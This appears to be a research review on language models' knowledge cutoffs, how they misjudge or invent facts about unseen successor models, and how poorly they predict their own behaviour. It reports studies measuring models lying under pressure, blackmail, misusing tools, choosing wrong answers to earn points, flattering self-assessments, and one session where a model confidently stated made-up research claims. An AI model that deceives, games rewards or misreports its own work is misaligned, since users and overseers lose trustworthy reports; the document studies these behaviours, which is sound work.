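Most models do place their cutoff too early. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. Each model had to answer briefly or say that it didn't know. Another model scored the answers, and the researchers used a statistical method to find dates when the average score dropped sharply. They also asked each model for its cutoff. Of the 34 models with at least one measurable drop, 21 gave a cutoff earlier than their last drop and only nine gave a later one. Grok-4, for example, answered questions well about news up to late 2024, which agrees with xAI's published cutoff of November 2024, but it gave a cutoff about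 a year earlier.

Thin coverage can't explain all of these errors. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its cutoff as September 2021, though its scores didn't drop until September 2023 and OpenAI gives an even later date. September 2021 is the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. GPT-OSS-120B may have learned the date from text by or about ChatGPT, as other models seem to have learned ChatGPT's name. The four Llama models made the opposite error, giving cutoffs later than their measured ones. Their answers matched the dates Meta publishes, presumably because Meta trained them to give those dates.

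The measured dates also have problems. Models from ten developers show a drop in January or February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such early drops may come from separate phases of training, but it would be odd for ten developers to end a phase within the same two months. The shared drop seems more likely to come from a change in the questions or in the news text that developers could collect.

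A model's cutoff can also vary by subject. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing for facts dated after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know the answers for facts dated up to early 2023. On the news questions, the same model's last drop came in September 2023, and Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. News about AI models is a different subject, so neither test shows exactly when a model's knowledge of competing models ends.

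GPT-5 was much better at locating the end of its knowledge than at judging whether it knew individual facts. Excluding questions that were too easy to guess, it answered 76% correctly, compared with 27% for random guessing. But it claimed to know only 38% of the full set of facts, and it answered correctly on 61% of those it said it didn't know. Its accuracy and the share of facts it claimed to know both fell after the third quarter of 2024, in line with OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. The successor calculation needs that date, so a model can misjudge which facts it knows and still work out that it is probably out of date.

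A model that estimates its training cutoff too early makes the most harmful errors when it doesn't know today's date. If it knows the date, it only overestimates how much time has passed since the cutoff, and therefore how likely a successor is. If it doesn't know the date and treats its cutoff as the present, it will also place the present too early. It may then dismiss a product it has read about because the launch date seems to be in the future.

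### Accepting any date or product

A developer could overcorrect by teaching a model that time has always passed, so that it accepts any date or product a user mentions. Some models already come close to this with dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues' prompting test used target years from 1900 to 2250, and OLMo2-7B and three Qwen3.5 models named the given year every time, including years before computers existed. They may just have been following the system prompt, which is normally sensible. Gemma 3 27B named the given year only 29.6% of the time, perhaps because it did not accept some of the years or because it failed to give a usable answer.

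GPT-5 also went along with false dates in Qian and colleagues' tests. The researchers asked it to predict economic figures, then repeated the request with an instruction to assume that today was a date just before the figures came out. With the instruction, the share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. For example, when told that it was December 31, 2020, it denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then gave the exact figure, 55.51, as its prediction. DeepSeek-V3.2, by contrast, claimed prior knowledge slightly more often when given a date. The instruction partly invited the models to play along, so GPT-5's answers don't prove that it believed the date. But a model that adapts its claims in this way might also deny knowing about another model it has read about.

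A model can check a claimed current date against its training cutoff. Any date before the cutoff is impossible, whoever supplies it. A date a year or two after it is ordinary. A date decades later is possible, since people can keep running a model whose weights they have downloaded, but the model would need much better evidence than a user's word to believe it.

A high chance that a product has some successor doesn't make any particular successor likely. Anthropic followed Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 with Opus 5, although the obvious guess was Opus 4.9. Fable 5.1 came after Fable 5, but the next Opus after Opus 5 was Opus 5.5. Someone who asked Opus 5 about "Opus 5.1" in October 2026 would have been asking about a product that Anthropic had never launched, even though Opus 5 had a successor by then.

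The probability also depends on how much time has passed. Eight days after Opus 5 came out, the formula gives only a 13% chance of any successor, and the regular gaps between real launches suggest that even this is too high. A user who said that day that a new Opus was out might have been right, but the calculation would have given little support for the claim. By late October, it would have supported saying that a newer Opus probably existed, but it couldn't have shown whether the model was called Opus 5.1.

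## What do models get wrong about models they have never seen?

If a user asks Opus 5 about Opus 5.5, Opus 5 can infer that some successor probably exists, but its training data contains nothing about this one. It can say so, search the web, or answer anyway. Models that answer anyway make four main kinds of error: they deny that the other model exists, assume it has the limits of older models, judge it by its developer's reputation, or invent details such as its size or release date.

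### Denying that the model exists

*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models a text and a list of their own names, and asked which model had written the text. GPT-5, one of the ten, ruled itself out in one answer, reasoning that "OpenAI's gpt-5 isn't released yet, so that's not real." Its training text had ended almost a year before its release, so it was repeating something that had once been true.

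A discussion among six models from 2026, hosted by the AI company Opper, contains milder denials. Each model had to name its own family, then the newest model it knew of in that family and in the other participants' families. Three started by naming the wrong family. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Kimi K3 said they were Claude, and Grok 4.6 said it was ChatGPT. GLM-5.3 knew of no Claude model after Claude 3.5 Sonnet and suggested that the newer ones might be hallucinations. Grok 4.6 wrote that it didn't know GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 "as shipped products", and took the names for labels used in the discussion. Claude Fable 5 didn't recognise its own name, but it concluded that Anthropic had probably released it after its training cutoff. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often each model reasons this way.

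Fable 5's reasoning is better, because having read nothing about a product is evidence that it doesn't exist only if the model would have read about it otherwise. Suppose a user mentions a Claude model that supposedly came out in 2024. Opus 5 would almost certainly have read about such a model, so having read nothing is strong evidence against it. If the supposed launch was in October 2026, Opus 5 would have read nothing either way, so this shouldn't change its estimate. It has to judge the claim on other grounds, such as how reliable the source is and whether the developer was due for a release.

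Anthropic seems to expect this error. In a system prompt that Willison reproduces, it gives the model the dates on which it suspended and restored access to Fable 5, and states that Claude doesn't deny the suspension happened.

### Giving it the limits of older models

A model can accept that newer models exist and still describe old ones as if they were current. In the discussion hosted by Opper, GPT-5.6 Sol first named GPT-4o, released in May 2024, as the newest OpenAI model it knew, although its training text runs to February 2026. Sol switched to GPT-5.2 only after Grok 4.6 mentioned it. Opus 5 named Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which fits Shankar's evidence that Opus 5's knowledge stops some months before its published cutoff.

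Errors of this size matter to someone choosing a model. Opus 5 put GPT-4o at roughly a third on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, and Opus 4.5 at around 80%. If Sol had based its judgment of whether OpenAI's best model could handle a programming job on GPT-4o, it would have described a model that fails most of the problems in that test.

A model's outdated beliefs can also end up in the software it writes. The forum thread *Why is Replit by default implementing depreciated LLM versions* is about Replit, whose AI agent writes programs for users. One reply calls the agent's use of old models a known issue with knowledge cutoffs and mentions an attempt to use GPT-3.5. Another suggests telling the agent to use GPT-4o and not to change the name, presumably because it had been changing names it didn't expect. The thread is weak evidence, but the problem is worse than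 a wrong sentence in a chat because a program that calls an outdated model will keep calling it until somebody notices.

Opus 5 tried to correct for its age. It reasoned that each half-generation had often added 5 to 15 points on tests like SWE-bench, so Opus 4.5 was probably one or more steps behind the best current models. The correction is in the right direction, but those gains can't be extrapolated far, since two gains of 15 points on top of 80% would exceed the maximum score. A model can infer from a trend that its successors are probably better, but not which tasks they can now do.

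### Judging it by its developer's reputation

A model that knows nothing about another model may still know a lot about the company behind it. Bai and colleagues collected 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words from each of ten models. GPT and Claude models wrote 40% of the texts, but when the models were asked to name the author, they chose GPT or Claude 94.0% of the time for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones. They named the right model just over 10% of the time, about what random guessing would achieve.

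Some of the models' written reasoning shows where these guesses came from. GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and GLM often described GPT, Claude and Gemini as the top tier and associated good writing with them. GLM, itself a Chinese model, reasoned that a Chinese model might have "certain stylistic patterns or limitations" in English. It also took "flash" in a Gemini model's name to mean that the model sacrificed depth for speed. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because Claude supposedly often uses the phrase "not merely X but Y". Gemini had written that text, and across the collection Gemini used "not merely" often, while Claude used it less.

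All ten models could say which family DeepSeek's model belonged to, yet they hardly ever named it as an author, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. They seem to have relied more on reputation than on what they knew.

Models can reasonably rely on reputation to some extent. For example, a new Opus will probably cost more than a new Haiku, because that has been true of every generation so far. But models go wrong when they treat such an expectation as an observation of the particular model. This error will most affect unseen models from little-known developers, since their good work may be mistaken for that of a more famous one.

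### Recognising a model by its writing

A model might recognise another model's writing better if it had read text by that model during training. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Li and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) tested this with nine models from five families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. The models solved maths problems, completed code, summarised news, chatted, and answered political and moral questions. Other models, and the models that had written the responses, then read single responses and picked one of the five families or "cannot identify".

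Readers picked the right family 33.8% of the time when the author model was released before their knowledge cutoff, and 14.9% of the time when it was released after. Random guessing among the six options would be right about 17% of the time, so the readers had essentially no ability to recognise unseen models. Choi and colleagues conclude that exposure to a model's output during training is a major factor in recognising it. That is plausible, but older models also differ from newer ones in other ways. For example, if more of the older authors were GPT models, a reader that tends to answer "GPT" would score better on them without recognising anything.

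Models seemed much better at recognising their own family. The study measures this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a reader's "Claude" answers that are right) with recall (the share of Claude texts that it labels as Claude):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On maths, news summaries and politics, GPT, Claude and Llama models scored between 0.33 and 0.37 on texts from their own families and mostly far lower on texts from others. DeepSeek, however, scored higher on GPT texts than on its own.

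Most of the self-recognition these scores seem to show could come from models naming their own family whatever they read. A model that always did this would have perfect recall. If all nine models wrote the same number of texts, a family with two models in the study would have written two-ninths of them, and always naming that family would give an F1 of 0.36. Mistral had only one model in the study, so the same strategy would give it 0.20. Its actual scores were between 0.16 and 0.21.

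The newer study by Bai and colleagues supports this reading. They also asked each model whether it had written a text. Each of the ten models had written a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models averaged only 82.1% on short texts and 72.3% on long ones. When they had to name the author, only four or five of the ten ever named themselves, and GPT-4.1 named itself every time. Bai and colleagues conclude that models can't recognise their own writing, while Choi and colleagues conclude that they can recognise their family's. The results conflict much less than the conclusions, since both studies found models giving the same answer regardless of the text.

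Both studies tested models that are now old. Choi and colleagues used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the most recent model in Bai and colleagues' list is GPT-5. In the earlier study, readers with stronger reasoning were somewhat better at identifying other model families, so current models may do better too. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which a model questions another agent, with no set limit, to find out whether they are the same model. The other agent may be a different model instructed to imitate it.

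A model's beliefs about another model can still be useful when it is told that model's name. Choi and colleagues had one model, the sender, explain maths problems to another, the solver. They told the sender either the solver's name or only that it was "another agent". When the sender knew the name, the accuracy of weak solvers, such as Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, rose by up to 10%, apparently because the sender gave them more structured explanations. The gains were more noticeable when a model explained a problem to itself or a sibling. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations worked about equally well whether or not it knew the solver's name.

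Strong solvers, such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, gained almost nothing. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the solvers' own reasoning ability. But R1 and Qwen3 also came out after the senders' training text ended, so the senders may have known too little about them to adapt an explanation. Testing weak solvers that the senders had never read about would help separate these two possible causes.

The researchers also had models answer questions twice, once knowing which model would judge the answers and once without knowing. In 19 of 25 pairings of writer and judge, the answers written for a known judge won more often than they lost. DeepSeek did worse with three of the five judges, including itself, when it knew which model was judging.

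### Why a model makes things up

There are few clear examples of a model inventing the size, price or release date of a real AI model it has never seen, but research on confabulation in general suggests how it could happen.

A sentence that begins "Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on" normally continues with a date, so after pretraining a model will tend to supply one even if it has never read the right one. Post-training could teach the model to stop and say that it doesn't know, but the scoring often works against this. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues from 2025 that training procedures encourage models to answer when uncertain. Suppose a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average, and admitting ignorance is worth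 zero. Over many questions, training on such scores strengthens guessing. (A scoring rule that rewards abstention would change the sum.)

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) introduces research on the computations inside Claude. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the researchers found a "default" circuit that makes Claude decline to answer. When Claude recognises something it knows about, other internal activity inhibits this circuit, so Claude answers. This mechanism can misfire when Claude recognises a name but lacks the particular fact, and Claude then produces a plausible answer instead of declining.

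A new version number on a familiar name could cause this misfire. "Claude Opus" appears throughout Opus 5's training text, so "Claude Opus 5.5" may be familiar enough to switch off the default refusal. Opus 5 would then have only facts about earlier Opus models to draw on, along with whatever usually follows such a name. This last step is an inference that Anthropic's finding makes plausible but doesn't establish.

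The closest test used people's names. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models short texts about someone who shared a name with one of 995 public figures, and asked for that person's occupation, age and country. Some texts contained none of this information, and the models were told to answer "cannot determine" in that case. In one such text, the only details about Sheryl Crow were that she liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave her occupation as entertainment. Across all the famous names, it filled in the public figure's occupation from memory 17.0% of the time. It never did this for invented names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did it for any name.

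Wang and Song also tested names that closely resembled a celebrity's. Luna never filled in a fact when only the first name or surname matched, and it did so only about 1% of the time when one letter of the full name was changed. Yet when shown such misspelled names on their own, Luna connected 79.2% of them to the celebrity. Recognizing the resemblance was therefore not enough to make Luna answer as if the person were the same, which counts against the idea that any familiar part of a name stops a model from refusing.

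Version numbers might still have a stronger effect than misspellings, because being an Opus is much better evidence of a model's likely price and ability than sharing a singer's surname is of a person's job. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) supports the idea that such links matter. In questions about scientists, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, so fame alone wasn't misleading them. The errors seemed to come from learned associations between a particular person and a particular institution, award or field. Wang and Song's instructions also made abstaining unusually easy, whereas someone asking casually about Opus 5.5 doesn't provide a "cannot determine" option.

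Luna's unsupported answers were true of the celebrities 98.6% of the time, because it was recalling facts about the right person. If it answered questions about a successor from memory in the same way, it would be recalling facts about a different model. Some of these, such as the developer's name, would still be true of the successor, but others, such as the price, might not be.

Incentives made Luna fill in missing facts more often. The rate for occupations rose from 17.0% to 29.3% when Wang and Song added a line promising a bonus for every definite label, and to 25.7% when they instead warned that they would remove annotators with low accuracy. These increases are consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument, though a line in a prompt isn't the same as months of training. Under the standard instructions, the problem arose only where the text left a fact out, and none of the models replaced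 stated facts with remembered ones, even when the text contradicted the real facts about the celebrity.

A model's wording may not show when it has started to guess. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a researcher's result files, but also made three unsupported claims about the research, including one about what a program did. It stated these claims as confidently as it presented the tables, and admitted making them up only after the researcher challenged it and it checked the documents.

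### Tests with invented names

Researchers can study confabulation more cleanly with things that don't exist, because any detail a model gives about them must be made up. Jung and Gonen built more than 60,000 names for such things by recombining parts of real names, and discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The names include medical terms such as "levamisole dermatitis" and events such as the "Delta Air train crash". They asked 23 models questions about them, and used another model to judge whether the model had abstained in each reply.

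The wording of the question made a large difference. Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain 9.0% of the time when asked whether an invented event, creative work or place existed, 30.8% when asked what the name referred to, 14.3% when asked for a date and 27.7% when asked for a location. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model, placed the invented Delta Air train crash in North Tarrytown, New York. Questions about meaning are a slightly unfair test, since a reader can make a sensible guess at what "levamisole dermatitis" would be, but making up a date or location is harder to excuse. For AI models, these results suggest that "When did Opus 5.1 come out?" is a riskier question than "Is there an Opus 5.1?"

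Newer and larger models weren't reliably better. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four kinds of question about these names. In the Qwen 3 family, failures fell as the models grew to 14 billion weights, then rose again at 32 billion. Some models with low failure rates also often abstained on questions about well-known things, so their low rates came partly from general caution. Similarly, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models often said they didn't know a little-known person, while others always produced a confident biography.

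A reply that abstains can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstentions by hand, and 17.2% included something false or non-existent about a related subject. For instance, Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that the Delta Air train crash had happened, but then described a plane that Delta had briefly grounded because of a derailed train. A model asked about Opus 5.5 could similarly say it doesn't know that model, then name the wrong one as the latest Opus.

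Models invent some kinds of fact more readily than others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with questions such as which instrument an invented person played. Some relations are nearly linear inside a model, meaning that one simple calculation turns its internal representation of a subject into an answer. The calculation gives a result even for a name the model doesn't know. The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer instead of refusing, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Nobody has established which facts about AI models involve nearly linear relations. If the relation between a model's name and its tier or typical use is nearly linear, those details would be easy to invent.

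Training a model to refuse when it doesn't know the answer may fail for questions about models it has never seen. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes false answers that draw on real associations with the subject from those that don't. Models could learn to refuse in cases without such associations, but this carried over to only 28% of the cases with them. Training directly on the cases with associations raised refusals to only 33%. False answers about an unseen Opus would mostly fall in this second group, since a model has many real associations with the name.

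Invented names are a fair substitute for obscure real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and set of names, Jung and Gonen found that how often models abstained on invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with how often they abstained on rare real names, compared with 0.31 for common names. This is encouraging because an unseen model is also something real that the model answering has read almost nothing about. But the benchmark has no category for AI models or other products with numbered versions, and most of its names lack a famous predecessor. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) includes AI systems among its 47 made-up entities, but it can't be used to estimate an error rate for them because the researchers kept only the entities that their model had already classified correctly.

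A model is right to say that an invented festival doesn't exist, and PhantomBench counts that reply as an abstention, but Opus 5 would be wrong to say the same about Opus 5.5. Training a model to dismiss every unfamiliar name could therefore improve its score on such tests while making it more likely to deny that its successors exist.

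## Do models know themselves better than they know other models?

A model that has read nothing about a sibling can still reason from its own behaviour. If Fable 5.2 wouldn't lie to a customer to close a sale, perhaps Mythos 5.2 wouldn't either. This reasoning works only if the sibling resembles the model and the model is right about how it behaves itself. Models know little about their own version and ability, but they may still know how they behave, just as a person who has forgotten their blood type may know that they would return a lost wallet.

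Philosophers call the special way people know their own mental states privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without observing your own behavior. A language model would have privileged access to a fact about itself if its report of that fact depended on internal states that an outside observer can't see.

A correct self-report isn't enough to show that a model knows itself better than it knows other models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and could then identify its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. The paper also describes later work in which a different model did just as well from the same prompt and sentence, because the style of the text revealed the setting. Researchers therefore usually compare a model with an outsider that has the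 same evidence.

### Predicting the next answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the first strong claim that models have privileged access. They showed a model a prompt and asked for one property of the answer it would give, such as the second character or whether the answer was an even number. A model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should reply "u". Because they asked for a property, the model couldn't succeed just by answering the prompt. They also didn't let it write out any reasoning.

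At first, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Since each model predicted itself better than the other model did, general ability can't explain the result. More examples didn't help much either, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

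In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Although they gave it no examples of predictions about its new behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour more often (35.4% of the time) than the old behaviour (21.7%).

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by computing part of its answer internally and using that to predict the property. This would also explain why the models couldn't predict the length of a long response, the mood of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, since none of these fits into one short internal computation. The researchers acknowledge that the tasks have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know how a model would answer a prompt can run the model.

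One of the failures was on a question closer to what a user would want to know, which was whether Llama would change its answer when challenged with something like "Are you sure?" Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time.

Researchers also dispute what the successes mean. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model could predict itself better than an outsider does simply because the two models differ, for instance in their training data. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports a related argument that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and that each model resembles itself most. Lindsey thinks that models do describe themselves better than others, because they can draw on the concepts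 they have learned, but that these experiments don't show any awareness of their own processing.

### Forecasting behaviour across many situations

Someone who asks how a model behaves usually wants to know how it acts across many situations, such as how often it gives in to pressure and on which subjects. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models know this about themselves, using nine evaluations. These cover demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, factual knowledge, giving in to a user who is wrong, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, breaking an airline's rules, passing customers to a human, lying under pressure, and extreme acts such as blackmail.

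Six of the study's twelve entries are small or mid-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving in to users, for example, each condition is an academic subject. The model answers multiple-choice questions correctly, the user insists on another option, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its answer in each subject. They also ask the model to predict these rates, then calculate the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the predicted rates rise exactly in line with the measured ones, and 0 means the two have no linear relation. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would give in 0% of the time in every subject, which scores 0 because the predictions don't distinguish between subjects.

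| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's measured behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, after seeing the exact test items | +0.24 |
| Its answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the same items | +0.28 |
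| The average of other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same items | +0.35 |
| The average of other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Seeing the exact items helped the models a great deal. They did about as well when the question wasn't about them as when it was, since the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 is well within the margin of error.

The +0.35 for other models' answers is a little misleading, because averaging several predictions cancels some of their errors. A fairer test compares one model's answers with each model's behaviour separately. On average, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour. If models knew much about their own behaviour, this gap should have been far larger.

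Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models have learned a general picture of how AI assistants behave, probably from text about AI assistants, and repeat it in the first person.

The correlations measure whether a predictor can pick out the situations in which a model is more likely to misbehave, so the +0.53 means that models tend to misbehave in the same situations. A predictor could have a high correlation and still be wrong about which model lies most.

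### Was there anything to know?

If all models behaved alike, a model with perfect self-knowledge would give the same answers as one that knew only about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the variation in each model's behaviour is specific to that model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling, c, is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, since rates measured from a limited number of trials contain random error. Dividing r_pool by c corrects for that error. Squaring the result gives the share of reliable variation that the other models' average accounts for. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the share specific to the model.

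Suppose a model's rates correlate at 0.54 with the other models' average, and the noise ceiling is 0.90. Dividing 0.54 by 0.90 gives 0.6, and squaring that gives 0.36. The other models therefore account for 36% of the reliable variation, and the remaining 64% is specific to this model. If the correlation were 0.88 instead, the model-specific share would be only about 4%.

The real shares cover almost this whole range. On factual knowledge the share was about 0.04, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means little. It was about 0.10 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. These are upper limits on what a model could report, because a model may have stable peculiarities that it can't describe. The estimates also depend on which other models are in the comparison.

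In the airline test, the models' predictions about themselves reached only +0.11, even with the exact items. This test should have been the best opportunity for self-knowledge, because the other models' average behaviour was no help there (−0.09). The result is noisy, because each model had only seven conditions in the final test. The items also showed only the start of a long exchange with a customer, so a model might know its own tendencies and still fail to foresee how the exchange would go.

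The item-based self-predictions show a small sign of self-knowledge. They had a correlation of +0.12 with the part of a model's behaviour that the other models' average did not explain. Most of this correlation came from the tests of demographic bias and of giving in to users. It could reflect self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the items well in ways that the other models' average misses.

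### A more flattering answer

Asking models about themselves clearly made their answers more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harm, models given a description predicted rates for themselves that were on average 15 percentage points lower than the rates they predicted for AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when they were given the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, models given a description predicted rates 7 points higher for themselves.

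The effect was strongest when a question made the behaviour sound bad. When the researchers described the test of whether models choose wrong answers for points in general terms, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would do so 75% of the time on average. When the description made clear that this meant picking an answer it believed was wrong, its prediction fell to zero.

Blandfort and Pawar recommend asking about AI agents in general to reduce this bias. That removes most of the average understatement but doesn't make individual predictions more accurate. When models predicted from a description alone, their average error was 27 points for AI in general and 25 points for themselves. In the test of choosing wrong answers to earn points, their estimates were on average 31 points too high for AI in general but only 2 points too low for themselves, so the more flattering estimate was also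 more accurate.

On PropensityBench, which tests whether models misuse tools under pressure, the researchers also asked six models about each other. All six gave the same flat denial for every named model, including competitors, so they were not simply favouring themselves over their rivals. Their answers varied more only when the question was about an unnamed AI agent. A model that says its sibling would never misuse a tool may therefore be giving the answer it would give about any named model.

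### Giving another model the same record

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models could predict their own behaviour better than an outsider could when both had a record of the models' past behaviour. They showed each model its measured rates on some conditions and asked it to predict the rest. The predictions had a correlation of +0.19 with the models' behaviour, compared with +0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4, which acted as an outside analyst with the same record.

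Claude Sonnet 4 might just be better at reading such records, so the researchers also had six models read both their own records and each other's. The correlation was +0.24 when models read their own records and +0.25 when they read other models' records. Telling a model whose record it was reading made no difference either.

The six models predicted from descriptions how well each named model would do on different academic subjects. The correlation between predicted and actual results was +0.16 when a model was asked about its own name and +0.15 when it was asked about another's. All five other models predicted Llama 3.3 70B's results better than it did.

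On the same subjects, when models saw the exact questions, their predictions fitted the results better when they were asked about themselves by name (+0.41) than about other models (+0.21). This gap may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model's predictions about another model fitted its own results better (+0.28) than the other model's (+0.21). Working through a question seems to affect the prediction whichever model the predictor is asked about. The advantage for a model's own behaviour came from the data the researchers used to develop their methods, and a related advantage almost disappeared in the final test. It still suggests that a model judging a sibling may report what it finds hard itself as what the sibling would find hard.

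More capable models were not clearly better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the three leading models than for the smaller ones. The margin of error on that difference runs from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible, and developers have released stronger models since.

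### Training models to describe themselves

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, August 2026) studied whether training could fix this. It uses "self-modelling" to mean correctly answering questions about one's own behaviour, by whatever means. Its benchmark includes nine kinds of question, such as whether a change to a prompt would change the model's answer, or how often a feature would appear in its responses.

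In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple maths problem. After the researchers added a short misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Both had said that the change wouldn't affect their answer. In another example, Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that it would use a function from a list of common built-ins in a short program, reasoning that this was the standard approach. It did so in only one of five attempts. Five attempts are very few, but its reasoning is what one would expect from a model describing how programmers usually write, with no knowledge of its own habits.

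Raw scores on such questions can mislead. If changes to the prompt affect a model's answer only 5% of the time, it can score 95% by always answering "no". Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple rule based on the model's overall behavior, without regard to the particular question.

Reinforcement learning on such questions raised the adjusted scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and some of the gains carried over to kinds of question they weren't trained on. The researchers then had models predict each other's behaviour. Qwen, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Self-prediction did have an advantage on one kind of question when Qwen was compared with GPT-OSS-20B. Training can evidently improve a model's answers about itself, but much of what the model learns seems to be how language models in general react to changes in a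 prompt.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reached a similar result with a design closer to that of Binder and colleagues. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model did as well on claims about the other model as that model did itself.

Training a model to predict its own behaviour also changes that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how readily the models agreed with statements. All four got better at predicting this tendency, but the training shifted it, considerably in Llama 3.3 70B and only slightly in Gemma 4 31B. A model trained this way may therefore partly describe how it behaved before the training. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours, so a developer would need to repeat the training for each behaviour and probably for each new version.

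### Overconfident about tasks, modest about rank

The same weakness matters when a model has to decide whether to attempt a job. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut ran three experiments to test models' predictions of their own success.

In the first, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its overall success rate, but most models' estimates still separated the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

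The second experiment added a cost to failure. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and was accepting about half the offers by the fifth one, so its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. The models' choices were reasonable given the chances they stated, so the main problem was that they overestimated those chances. (A model that does this will also keep work it should have passed to another model.)

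In the third experiment, ten models worked on problems from SWE-bench Verified and estimated their chance of success after each step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail.

This overconfidence is compatible with Variengien's finding that recent models rate themselves too low on the Epoch index, because the index only compares models with each other. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks and GPT-5 can solve 45%. If the model expects to solve 75% and expects GPT-5 to solve 80%, it is overconfident about the tasks but still ranks itself too low.

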